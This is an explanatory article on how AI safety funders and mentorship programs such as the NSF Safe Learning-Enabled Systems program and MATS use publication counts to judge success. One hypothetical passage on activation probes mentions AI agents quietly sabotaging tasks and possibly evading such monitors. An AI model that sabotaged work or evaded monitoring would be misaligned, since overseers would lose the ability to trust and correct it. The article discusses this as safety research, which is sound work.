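# Publication counts as a measure of success in AI safety funding and training programs

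## How papers become a measure of a safety program's success

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments and philanthropies fund it partly through research grants and mentorship programs, in which newcomers spend weeks or months doing safety research under an experienced researcher. Many of these programs report their results as publication counts, which are tallies of papers, conference acceptances, or citations by later papers.

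Funders of AI safety work want to lower the risk from AI, but they cannot observe whether it has fallen within the life of a grant. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research, with a typical project lasting six months to two years. Grants under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Science Foundation program in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures, could run for up to three or four years. Open Philanthropy was most concerned about dangers from AI systems more capable than those of the day, so the harm might occur long after the last payment. Papers appear sooner, and a funder can count them the year after it pays a team.

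### Outputs, outcomes and impact

A project's output is what it produces, such as a paper. Its outcome is what changes as a result, and its impact is the final benefit the funder wants, which here is lower risk from AI.

A hypothetical project might study activation monitoring, one of the topics in Open Philanthropy's call. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it works out an answer. A researcher records an AI agent's activations over thousands of tasks, some that the agent did honestly and some that it quietly sabotaged, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. After fourteen months, the project's outputs are a working probe, a dataset, and a paper accepted by a leading conference.

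The project has an outcome if somebody outside it then acts differently. For example, an AI company might run the probe on its own agents and have staff investigate each alarm. But the probe may work on the model in the paper and fail on its successor, or raise so many false alarms that the staff switch it off. The company might also learn the method from a blog post, which would be an outcome with no paper to count. A negative result can also lead to a useful outcome. If the researcher finds that agents can evade probes, the company might drop a plan to rely on probes.

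For the project to have an impact, the company's agents must do less damage than they would have done without the probe. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and when disasters are rare, what did happen is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that the project cuts it to 0.9%, which would be an extraordinary return on one grant. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over three years rises only from 97.0% to 97.3%, so a funder who sees none in that time learns almost nothing about whether the grant worked.

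Funders call a stated sequence like this, from probe to adoption to safer agents, a theory of change. A publication count covers only the first step. It is a proxy measure, an easily counted substitute for something hard to measure, and its accuracy depends on how often the later steps follow.

### Where publications enter a program

A program's staff can consider publications when they select applicants, set deadlines for the work, report results, and ask their own funders for more money. This puts pressure on different people at different times.

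A program's selection process can influence researchers before the program pays them anything. Reviewers use an applicant's past work to judge what the applicant will do next. The National Science Foundation told its reviewers to consider how well qualified the individual, team or organization was. That criterion does not mention papers, though a publication list is the obvious place for an academic reviewer to look. Where reviewers rely on publications, anyone who hopes to apply has a reason to publish, years beforehand, on whatever topics conferences accept. Someone with unusual interests and few papers may never get in. Funders can make it easier to apply. For example, Open Philanthropy first asked for a 300-word expression of interest, and encouraged researchers who had barely thought about its topics to apply.

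When a program uses a conference deadline as a milestone, the deadline affects what its fellows research. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set May 6 as its 2026 deadline for full papers. A fellow who starts in February and aims for that date has about three months, and will sensibly choose a question they can answer in that time. This narrows the choice of questions even if the program's staff never look at which papers are accepted.

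Grantees report their results after each year of work and when the project ends. The National Science Foundation required annual and final reports covering accomplishments, participants, publications and other products. Grantees who failed to file a report faced delays to further funding and to pending proposals, but the agency set no penalty for listing few papers. A count of papers in these reports can simply be a record, and it changes grantees' behavior only to the extent that they expect someone to judge them by it later.

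Program staff can most reasonably expect a donor to consider paper acceptances when they apply for renewed funding. The donor is then judging the program as a whole, and staff, rather than individual researchers, choose which mentors to invite, which applicants to admit, and which projects to approve. Staff who expect acceptances to influence the donor have a reason to favor mentors who publish reliably, and fellows may then do more publishable work without being told to. Project reports can inform funding decisions. The National Science Foundation said that it would share information from project reports with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which had put money into the NSF program, although sharing reports does not show that later grants depend on them.

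Evidence about one of these points is therefore a poor guide to the others. A program may list forty papers in its annual report without having chosen its fellows by their papers, or select almost entirely on track record without ever publishing a tally.

### How the main conferences work

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The three most prestigious general ones ("the main conferences" below) are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

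Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, and the organizers throw out papers that break the rules (desk rejection). Several reviewers score each remaining paper, and the authors reply to the reviews. An area chair oversees the reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML expects its area chairs to have substantial reviewing experience and broad knowledge of the field. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that area chairs sometimes argued successfully for papers that reviewers disliked, and that some highly rated papers were rejected after an area chair found a serious flaw. The 2025 conference needed 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, and the program chairs acknowledged that recruiting so many people makes decisions noisier. For 2026, NeurIPS scheduled its decisions for September 24,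 about twenty weeks after the deadline.

These conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. The table draws on the NeurIPS chairs' account and the fact sheets of ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). ICLR's 2026 acceptances come from its retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026), and ICML's 2025 figures come from an official conference email that a user quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

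| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These rates are not all calculated from the same set of papers. ICLR divided its 2026 acceptances by all valid submissions, including 5,042 withdrawn papers. It accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. ICML's 2025 rate excludes desk-rejected papers.

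Growth in the number of papers a conference accepts matters more than its acceptance rate when a program's paper counts are compared from year to year. ICML accepted twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2025 at almost the same rate, so a safety program whose ICML papers doubled between those years only kept its share of the accepted papers.

Researchers can also raise their publication count by splitting one body of work into several papers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, criticizes "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme, and says that generative AI tools have made the problem worse.

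The table covers only main-track papers, which are accepted to a conference's main program. Workshop papers appear at smaller, less selective meetings attached to the conference. NeurIPS (2025) describes its workshops as "a less formal setting for the exchange of ideas". Workshop papers have no single acceptance rate because each workshop that takes papers issues its own call for them. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals to hold a workshop, but that 22% is not an acceptance rate for papers. The workshop calendar suits short projects better. Many organizers used the suggested submission date of August 29, so a fellow who began in June 2026, too late for the main track, could still aim for a workshop that year.

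A program's headline total may combine main-track and workshop papers. MCML (2026), a machine learning research center in Munich and not a safety program, announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026 and reported that 94 were in the main track and 16 at workshops. Without that breakdown, readers cannot tell how selective the venues were. Authors may also present early results at a workshop and later publish the full paper in a main track, so a careless tally counts the same research twice.

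A main-track acceptance can help a young researcher get a job or a doctoral place. An employer or admissions committee may be unable to judge a paper on probes, but will know that NeurIPS rejects three papers in four. Past publication also affects how many papers a person may submit to ICLR. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author, and of one for "new authors", who have never published at certain venues. Established researchers can therefore spread the risk of rejection over many papers.

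### Citations and the h-index

A paper's acceptance records the opinion of a few reviewers before publication. Citations show how much later authors refer to the work, and programs that count them sometimes condense them into an h-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose four papers are cited 10, 6, 3 and 1 times has an h-index of 3, because three of the papers have at least 3 citations but only two have at least 4.

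The h-index rewards a run of moderately cited papers and barely reflects a single very influential one. If a researcher has an h-index of 3 and their top paper goes from 10 citations to 1,000, the index stays at 3. It also can't exceed the number of papers, so a newcomer with two publications scores at most 2, however good they are. When a program pools the papers of all its alumni into one h-index, the figure tends to rise with the number of alumni and the years their papers have had to collect citations, so a large, old program will usually score higher than a small, new one, whatever the quality of the research.

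### What safety funders meant to offset

Mainstream incentives in machine learning are the rewards for the topics and styles of work that conference reviewers and employers favor. One common way to earn them is to build a system that scores higher than earlier systems on a standard test. Much of this work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety.

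The National Science Foundation based its call for proposals on the premise that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Researchers usually evaluate a machine learning system on a fixed set of test cases, and the agency argued that this gives only limited assurance when the system is used in conditions nobody has seen before. It ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. This excluded work that was already in demand elsewhere, though the agency was setting the scope of a grant program and did not criticize conferences.

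Safety research has fashions too. Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find out what a model's activations represent, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which were then the most widely studied technique for this.

A safety program that measures its success by acceptances at the main conferences relies partly on mainstream reviewers to judge its work. Supporters consider the count a sound measure because independent experts filter out weak work and acceptance brings safety research to the wider field's attention. Critics argue that the count recreates the incentives these programs were supposed to offset, because researchers who need acceptances will drift toward work that reviewers already like. Others think the count matters less than who chooses the topics and the people, because those choices determine most of what a program will study before anyone has written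 a paper.

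## The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program: its stated test of success and its reported results

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program on February 27, 2023, with a call for proposals numbered NSF 23-562. A learning-enabled system is one with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car or an automated power grid. NSF planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine projects a year. Researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply by May 26, 2023, or by January 16, 2024.

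NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million for up to four years. Synergy teams had to run experiments on a real learning-enabled system. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total, to pass on to projects "aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems".

### The test of success

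In the call, NSF said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to use in unpredictable environments and back that explanation with "rigorous evidence that the system satisfies precise safety specifications". For a delivery robot, the informal explanation might be that it stops whenever it cannot identify what is in front of it. The specification would state how far from a person it must stop and at what speeds, and the evidence might be a mathematical proof or a long series of trials.

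This test does not mention papers. It describes an outcome, and a team could publish ten papers without bringing it about.

The test is hard to apply. NSF did not say how many developers had to meet the standard, for which systems, or by when, and it did not name anyone to check. Developers might also meet the standard through work that NSF did not fund. The test gave applicants a goal, but NSF could not use it to judge in 2027 whether it had spent $20 million well.

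In its general principles for reviewing proposals, NSF warns that assessing a small activity in isolation is unlikely to be meaningful, and that it may be better to assess the wider benefits of research across many projects together. Each investigator must still set clear goals and plan how to document the project's outputs.

### What applicants had to propose

NSF did not fund projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance, which ruled out some useful work. A more accurate image classifier would probably make a self-driving car crash less often, but that alone did not qualify a proposal to build one. The rule also made it harder for applicants to present ordinary capabilities research as safety research. NSF separately excluded projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or rare, extreme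 events.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, and gave no reason for this in the call. For example, a team could request money to study how a self-driving car performs in fog, but not how it performs when someone puts stickers on road signs to fool it.

Every proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it:

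- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the system as a whole, and why it matters there.
- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a method for establishing how far it is.
- **Validation:** how the team will test its methods, through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

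A project at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University is an example of the work NSF wanted. In the abstract in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the investigators proposed methods that give both a yes-or-no verdict on a system's safety and a numerical measure of it. A fuller copy on FindGrants, a grant-listing site, describes a new formal language for specifying how a system must behave over time when its neural networks are uncertain. The team then planned to try its tools on F1Tenth, a testbed of small physical self-driving cars with a matching simulator.

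None of the four sections requires a publication plan. But a team that carried out such a proposal would have a precise claim, a method and an experiment, which is most of what a conference paper needs. The call did not force investigators to choose between doing the work they had promised and publishing.

### Where publications came in

NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts in its field, who judge its intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society. For this program, they also judged the four required sections. NSF asks reviewers whether the plan includes a way to assess success and, as described earlier, how well qualified the team is. Since the reviewers came from the applicant's own field, a "well qualified" control theorist was presumably one respected by other control theorists, even if they had never worked on safety.

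Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had strong views about which AI risks mattered, but they left the choice of projects to NSF's ordinary academic peer review. They had no formal vote, though they could observe the review and read panel summaries and reviews with the names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

Publications matter more once a grant has begun, because investigators list them in their project reports. NSF also requires a project outcomes report, a short summary for the public, within 120 days of a grant's end, and posts it exactly as submitted. Papers from the program must acknowledge the support of NSF and its partners, and NSF's sample wording includes the grant number. Anyone could count the program's papers by searching for those numbers, though NSF does not appear to have published a count.

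### What NSF funded

The first round was slightly larger than planned, with NSF announcing 11 projects worth $10.9 million. Most dealt with machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems under rare or unexpected conditions. Only two of the 11, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois, were mainly about generative AI. Open Philanthropy had classed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so the projects selected through peer review did not closely match the subject it had meant to fund.

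No comparable announcement gives a total for the second round. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, lists 21 short talks that the program's investigators gave in February 2025. Ten of the talks do not match any first-round project, and most of these were probably about second-round projects. The subjects of these ten include home robots, self-driving cars in near-collisions, editing information inside AI models, and the long-term safety of systems in which people and AI influence each other.

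Three second-round projects are easier to identify. *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* (Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche, 2025) described a Synergy project on robots that help older people at home. The University of New Hampshire records the award as $1,499,417, $583 below the limit. A Purdue project tests and repairs the software of self-driving cars. A project at Cornell and Georgia Tech combines machine learning that uses an explicit model of its surroundings with machine learning that does not.

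### Promises and papers in four first-round projects

The investigators' talks and papers show what four of the projects had produced by early 2025, a little over a year into the program, and these results can be compared with what NSF said the projects would do.

The Penn and Berkeley team promised designs that make a principled trade-off between keeping a system safe and letting it explore to learn. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) places their project among the smaller Foundation projects. In their 2025 talk, *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, Matni, Pappas and Recht asked, "Are meaningful safety guarantees even possible?" and presented a result about controlling a machine whose exact dynamics are unknown.

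Suppose that a few unknown constants, written θ, determine how the machine responds to commands. An engineer uses recorded data to calculate a best estimate, θ̂, and a set G of other values that also fit the data reasonably well. Let J(π, θ) be the cost of running controller π on a machine with constants θ. The engineer can then choose a controller in at least three ways:

- Certainty-equivalent control minimizes J(π, θ̂), as if the estimate were exactly right. It performs well when the estimate is good but is unreliable when data are scarce.
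- Robust control minimizes the largest value of J(π, θ) for any θ in G. It is reliable with little data but too cautious.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average of J(π, θ) over G. Robot engineers already do something similar when they train a controller in many varied simulations before using it on a real robot.

Matni and colleagues argued that domain randomization performs well and is reliable with little data. This helps engineers who must choose a controller before they know much about the machine. Its guarantee is weaker than that of robust control, however, because a controller that performs well on average can still do badly on a few of the machines in G.

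The talk ended with five "relevant papers", but that label doesn't establish how many of them the grant paid for. One was at ICLR, two were at specialist meetings on robotics and on learning for control, and two were preprints. The ICLR paper was about learning efficiently from uneven data, and its title does not mention safety. The learning-for-control paper has "guarantees" in its title and uses conformal prediction, which puts a margin around each forecast so that the true value falls inside with a chosen probability. A count of only main-conference papers would include the ICLR paper but not this one, although this one looks closer to what NSF asked for.

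**Wisconsin.** NSF expected this project to produce algorithms that detect when a system meets data unlike anything in its training. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, gave the example of a driving model that meets an unfamiliar object, labels it a billboard with 95% confidence, and judges it safe to drive on. They planned to learn from data gathered before and during a system's use, and to extend the work to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They cited one paper of their own, a 2025 preprint about how models that handle both images and text perform on unfamiliar inputs. It fits the last part of the plan, but it studies how such models behave and is still far from a detector that a carmaker could install.

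**Harvard.** NSF's announcement promised "solid theoretical assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior". The team brought an impossibility result about watermarks to the 2025 meeting. Watermarks are hidden statistical signals that let somebody check later whether a given model produced a text or image. A watermark is "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output much worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions the researchers consider natural.

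The proof is valuable because a government or company that knows about it can avoid relying on watermarks to catch determined cheats. But it does not help a developer show that any system is safe, and because it concerns what an attacker can do, it comes close to the subject that NSF had excluded. It is also doubtful how much credit the program should get, because the researchers had probably done most of the work before any grant money arrived. The paper was public by November 2023, less than six months after the first deadline for proposals.

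The paper would still count as a success if measured by publications. ICML accepted it for 2024, and Zhang and colleagues also presented it as a talk at an ICLR workshop that year, so a count that didn't check for duplicates would include it twice.

**Virginia.** This team promised a way to stress-test self-driving car software and then improve it so that the same failures do not recur. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024), a preprint that bears the project's name, describes a framework that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to create difficult traffic scenarios in a simulator and find rare but critical failures that road tests would miss. Of the four projects, this one's output most closely matched its promise, yet in November 2024 it would have added nothing to a count of papers at the main conferences. Such a search can show that the software was unsafe in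 specific cases, but it cannot prove the software safe, even if it finds no failures.

These four projects named eight papers. Two were at the main conferences, two were at specialist meetings, and four were preprints at the time. The sample is small and includes only what investigators chose to mention in short talks, so it cannot show how the program performed overall. It does suggest that counting only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers would be a poor summary of this program, because many of its researchers work in fields with their own conferences. Mainstream incentives may still affect those researchers, but they often need to satisfy reviewers in robotics or control.

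### How far the topics moved

Some investigators used the program to continue work they were already doing. The University of Wisconsin-Madison reported in *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023) that Li had won an earlier NSF grant called "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild". It aimed to develop safe and adaptive learning algorithms for open-world environments, which is very close to the aim of Li's later project. Begum also had an earlier NSF award, listed on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems. That award was for work on robots that learn movements from human demonstrations so that they can guide exercise training. The newer project is about robots that learn household care tasks, also from demonstrations.

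The change in research question matters more than the overlap in technique. Begum and colleagues said in their talk that a robot trained by imitation "has no notion of safety", and the new grant funds them to address this problem. One would expect such a modest shift when reviewers value experience and the call requires a safety plan. It is weak evidence that NSF drew people into safety from distant subjects, and two investigators are too few to settle whether it did.

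The call affected how applicants described their work. The Cornell and Georgia Tech abstract, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (CPS-VO), repeats the call's sentence about the limits of fixed test sets almost word for word. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis promised a monitor for unsafe behavior and a learning method guaranteed to settle within a set time. Vamvoudakis already specialized in reinforcement learning and control theory, so the call may have changed the description of the research more than its methods.

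A grant can also benefit researchers regardless of what they publish from it. Naira Hovakimyan, who leads the Illinois project on autonomous systems, called the award "very prestigious" in a university article by Taylor Tucker. An investigator can list such an award on a CV years before any results appear.

### What the investigators said in 2025

The program's investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. Most of the program's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves correctly), so the organizer, computer scientist Rajeev Alur, also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language models. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) presents the meeting's findings.

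Participants presented their projects in talks and posters, but the report is a research agenda. It does not list the program's papers, assess individual projects, or apply NSF's own test of success. However, the gaps that participants identified are directly relevant to that test.

NSF wanted precise safety specifications, but participants could not agree on one concise definition of safety. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may cause harm in the home of someone who needs assistance. The participants asked for formal languages that could express such differences and combine absolute rules with statistical ones.

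NSF also wanted rigorous evidence, but each available method had a serious weakness. Formal verification can prove that a system behaves safely even in the worst case, but it becomes impractical for large models and is hard to apply to requirements that depend on meaning, such as recognizing a pedestrian. A standard benchmark for it is ACAS Xu, a family of small neural networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. Statistical methods can handle larger systems but may miss rare events, and their guarantees can fail when conditions change. Engineers can monitor a system while it runs, but they often have no correct answer to compare its behavior with. Participants also wanted more realistic benchmarks.

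So two years after the call, developers of most complex systems could not yet have met NSF's standard. This is only a mild criticism of the program, because the problems are hard and the second-round projects with published start dates were only about five months old.

One of the four working groups at the meeting discussed attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, the subject that NSF had excluded. Its members were interested in language models and AI agents, which attackers can manipulate through input text or training data. The exclusion makes sense for a drone that has to cope with wind, but it is harder to maintain for a chatbot because some users try to make it misbehave.

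Participants also argued that safety is a good subject for government-funded academics because companies find it difficult to make money from it and so give it a lower priority. On this view, the program had to make up for commercial incentives at least as much as for the preferences of conference reviewers.

### After the second round

The program has not continued. NSF has archived its call, which had only two deadlines, and the program page lists no later deadline. Nothing on the page suggests that NSF ended the program early or because it was disappointed with the results. Open Philanthropy ran its own, larger call in 2025.

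NSF does not appear to have published an evaluation. Its program page links to the funded projects but does not assess them, even though NSF's review principles favor judging such work across many projects together. The outcomes reports may eventually provide some of the missing information, but most are not due yet. A three-year grant that began in October 2023 would have ended in September 2026, so its report would be due by late January 2027. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* lists September 30, 2027, as the end date for the Purdue grant and for Georgia Tech's part of its project with Cornell, so those reports are due by late January 2028. The New Hampshire team's report is due by the end of December 2028.

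## What mentorship programs count, with MATS as the main case

MATS is one of the largest AI safety mentorship programs, and its staff have released several years of data on what its fellows go on to do. The name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security (formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars). The program began in late 2021, and by 2026 each cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows do research under a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, and about three in four then continue in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

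The MATS mission statement describes helping to "grow the next generation of researchers" and does not mention paper counts. Its theory of change depends mainly on newcomers learning by working with an expert, then joining safety teams, founding new ones or doing independent research. By this standard, a fellow who publishes nothing but becomes a good safety researcher is a success, whereas three papers from a fellow who then leaves the field are at best a partial success.

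### Choosing fellows

For most of its history, MATS let mentors choose their own fellows. In winter 2023–24 it admitted 15% of 429 applicants, and many mentors used difficult questions or small research tasks to choose among them. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a problem and present what they find. Tasks like this let applicants with no papers show what they can do.

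Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, discussed admissions in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said the most important evidence about an applicant takes a lot of effort to produce, such as good earlier research, a finished product, or a reference from somebody important. The host concluded that in practice applicants need some tangible research output, which does not have to be a conference paper. According to Kidd, about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree and about 15% already have a PhD.

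MATS centralized the early rounds of selection for its summer 2026 cohort. The details come from MATS (2026), a working analysis, dated May 10, 2026, of application data. The analysis is unsigned, is hosted outside MATS's web domain, and appears to be partly machine-written (one passage ends with "Saved to project memory"). It lists many of its own weaknesses, including small samples and a faulty application form, and its text and tables sometimes conflict. But it has far more detail than MATS's public pages on how publications factor into the program.

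About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest against written criteria. Applicants for experimental research received a composite score C:

C = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

Here R is the grade for research skills, T for technical execution (programming, machine learning engineering and mathematics), and S for soft skills. The multiplier m depends on how closely an applicant's experience fits the projects they applied to. It is 1 for a direct fit, 0.85 for an adjacent one and 0.60 for a distant one. For example, an applicant graded 80 for research skills and 70 for each of the others has a composite score of 75 if their experience is directly relevant, but 59 if it is in a distant subject.

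The formula has no separate term for publications, though papers would presumably raise the grade for research skills. If so, papers on an unrelated subject help an applicant much less than papers on a mentor's own subject. This weakens the incentive to publish on whatever topics conferences accept, but it also puts people with unusual interests at a disadvantage. Mentors ranked the roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores, and MATS made about 120 offers.

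In two earlier cohorts, reviewers had given applicants a separate score for their publication record. Another part of the analysis, MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, tested whether application data could predict which fellows would publish after the program. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fellow who published a higher score than a randomly chosen fellow who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.78 across four cohorts.

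That is moderately good, but the test was easy because it used the same fellows whose data the models were built on. The samples were also small, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were all below 0.6.

The publication-record score contributed most to the predictions in the two cohorts that had it, which is unsurprising because people who have published before tend to publish again. The analysis called it the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommended keeping a similar question for autumn 2026. But the sample had 21 fellows from one of these cohorts and 87 from the other, and only 12 or 13 of those 87 had published (two tables give different counts).

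A program that selects people who are likely to publish, and then reports how much they published, will look productive even if it taught them nothing. The recommendation has some other support, because MATS also linked it to an analysis of how mentors rated fellows' work. MATS advised dropping or playing down a programming test that had predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

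The advice is somewhat at odds with how MATS describes itself to applicants. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook" and welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience. A publication-record score favors people those pipelines have already identified. How much it favors them depends on how heavily reviewers weigh the score, which the analysis does not establish.

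### Deadlines and the job market

The clearest evidence that conferences influence fellows' work comes from a MATS retrospective on its April to July 2024 extension. NeurIPS papers were due on May 22, and papers for an ICML workshop on interpretability were due a week later. Staff observed that such dates "tend to be important milestones for scholars and shape their approach and focus". The fellows had begun their main program on January 8, so anyone aiming for NeurIPS had about 19 weeks to produce a paper.

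MATS did not treat this as a problem. Its research managers, who help fellows plan and carry out projects, concentrated on helping them prepare papers for conferences. Staff thought that many fellows would benefit from matching their project timelines to conference deadlines, and considered adding informal milestones to encourage this. They gave no example of a fellow who abandoned an important question because it would take too long, so the retrospective shows that deadlines influenced the work but not that they made it worse. Some fellows may have written up half-finished projects only because they had a deadline. Many fellows said they did not produce work that others could easily read and judge until the extension.

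About 75% of the 36 extension fellows published something, including blog posts and code as well as papers. The retrospective also reports that 57% had a conference or peer-reviewed paper. Its summary describes this as 57% of those who published (about 15 people), but a later passage describes it as 57% of the whole cohort (about 21). The two surveys behind the retrospective reached only 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows, so both estimates are uncertain.

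Fellows have a practical reason to care about papers. At the end of the main program in winter 2023–24, over 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. That share had fallen over the ten weeks, but it had risen during the previous summer's program. Staff suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects and spent less time changing direction or doing work they could not publish. If that is right, fellows moved toward publishable work even though the program did not require them to produce a paper.

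Mentors thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. This is a forecast of ability, so it doesn't belong in a count of papers.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a fellow who finishes without a strong piece of work may struggle, because having MATS on a résumé is often not enough to get a job. But papers may matter less to employers than fellows assume. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many technical organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers and could not risk a bad hire. They most wanted to have worked with the candidate, or to hear from a trusted colleague who had, and they learned more from this than from publications. The interviews were informal and MATS chose whom to approach, so they are better evidence of what employers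 prefer than of how strongly they prefer it.

A fellow usually gets the paper and the mentor's reference from the same project, so their effects are hard to separate. Publishing does not guarantee work. The 2024 extension cohort would have looked like a clear success if judged only by its papers, but three of the 18 fellows who answered the later survey were unemployed about five months after the extension ended. MATS called this unemployment a "partial failure" of its efforts to prepare people for leaving. It also found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier AI company and then did so.

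### How many fellows publish

The May 2026 analysis matched application records to a tracker of alumni publications. In MATS's numbering, 6.0 is the main program of summer 2024 and 6.1 is the extension that followed. The analysis assigned each person to the last cohort they took part in, so the row for 6.0 leaves out everyone who went on to 6.1, and those people were more likely to publish. The table shows the two groups separately, using figures from MATS.

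| Cohort | Main program only: published | Continued to extension: published | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 12 of 87 (14%) | not yet separate | 14% |

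The drop in the last column is much more likely to reflect how little time fellows had had to publish than a collapse of MATS. By the analysis's estimate, fellows in cohort 9 had had about six months to publish, and those in cohort 6 about two years. The analysis is dated four days after the 2026 NeurIPS deadline, months before the conference announced its decisions. A cohort 9 fellow who had just submitted a paper there without posting it online would have counted as unpublished.

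Figures from cohort 8 support this explanation. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 6 of the 18 respondents from that cohort's extension (33%) reported a publication. By May 2026, the tracker listed one for 47 of 75 (63%). The survey and the tracker may define a publication differently. However, successful alumni are more likely to answer surveys, so the survey was more likely to overstate the early rate than to understate it.

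It is harder to explain why extension fellows published more. They had extra months of funding and help with writing, but some of the gap probably reflects selection. In 2024, MATS chose them partly on their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans, and required most to find outside funding.

The tracker's coverage is also incomplete. Its row for the 2024 extension lists 25 fellows, but the extension had 36, perhaps because some returned for a later cohort. The table also treats one paper the same as ten, although in cohort 6 the median was three papers among those who continued and one among those who did not.

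None of these figures separates main-track papers from workshop papers or preprints. The 2025 survey comes closer, because it included a question about papers at top-tier conferences. In MATS's tabulated results, the share of respondents who reported one ranges from 13% (two of 15) to 75% (three of four) across cohorts. Such small groups make the percentages less informative. Across all cohorts, about 35 of 106 respondents (33%) reported a top-tier paper and about 68 (64%) reported a publication of any kind.

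So roughly half of the respondents who had published had done so at a venue they considered top-tier. This self-reported share could be too high, since a fellow with a workshop paper at NeurIPS might reasonably have answered yes. It could also be too low, because the analysis treated blank answers as no.

### What alumni say about their own papers

MATS had run a similar survey in the first half of 2024, covering its first four programs. Of the 72 alumni who responded (46% of those eligible), 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The true rate among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from about 31%, if no nonrespondents had published, to about 85%, if all of them had. It was probably somewhat above the middle of that range, but the survey alone does not narrow it much.

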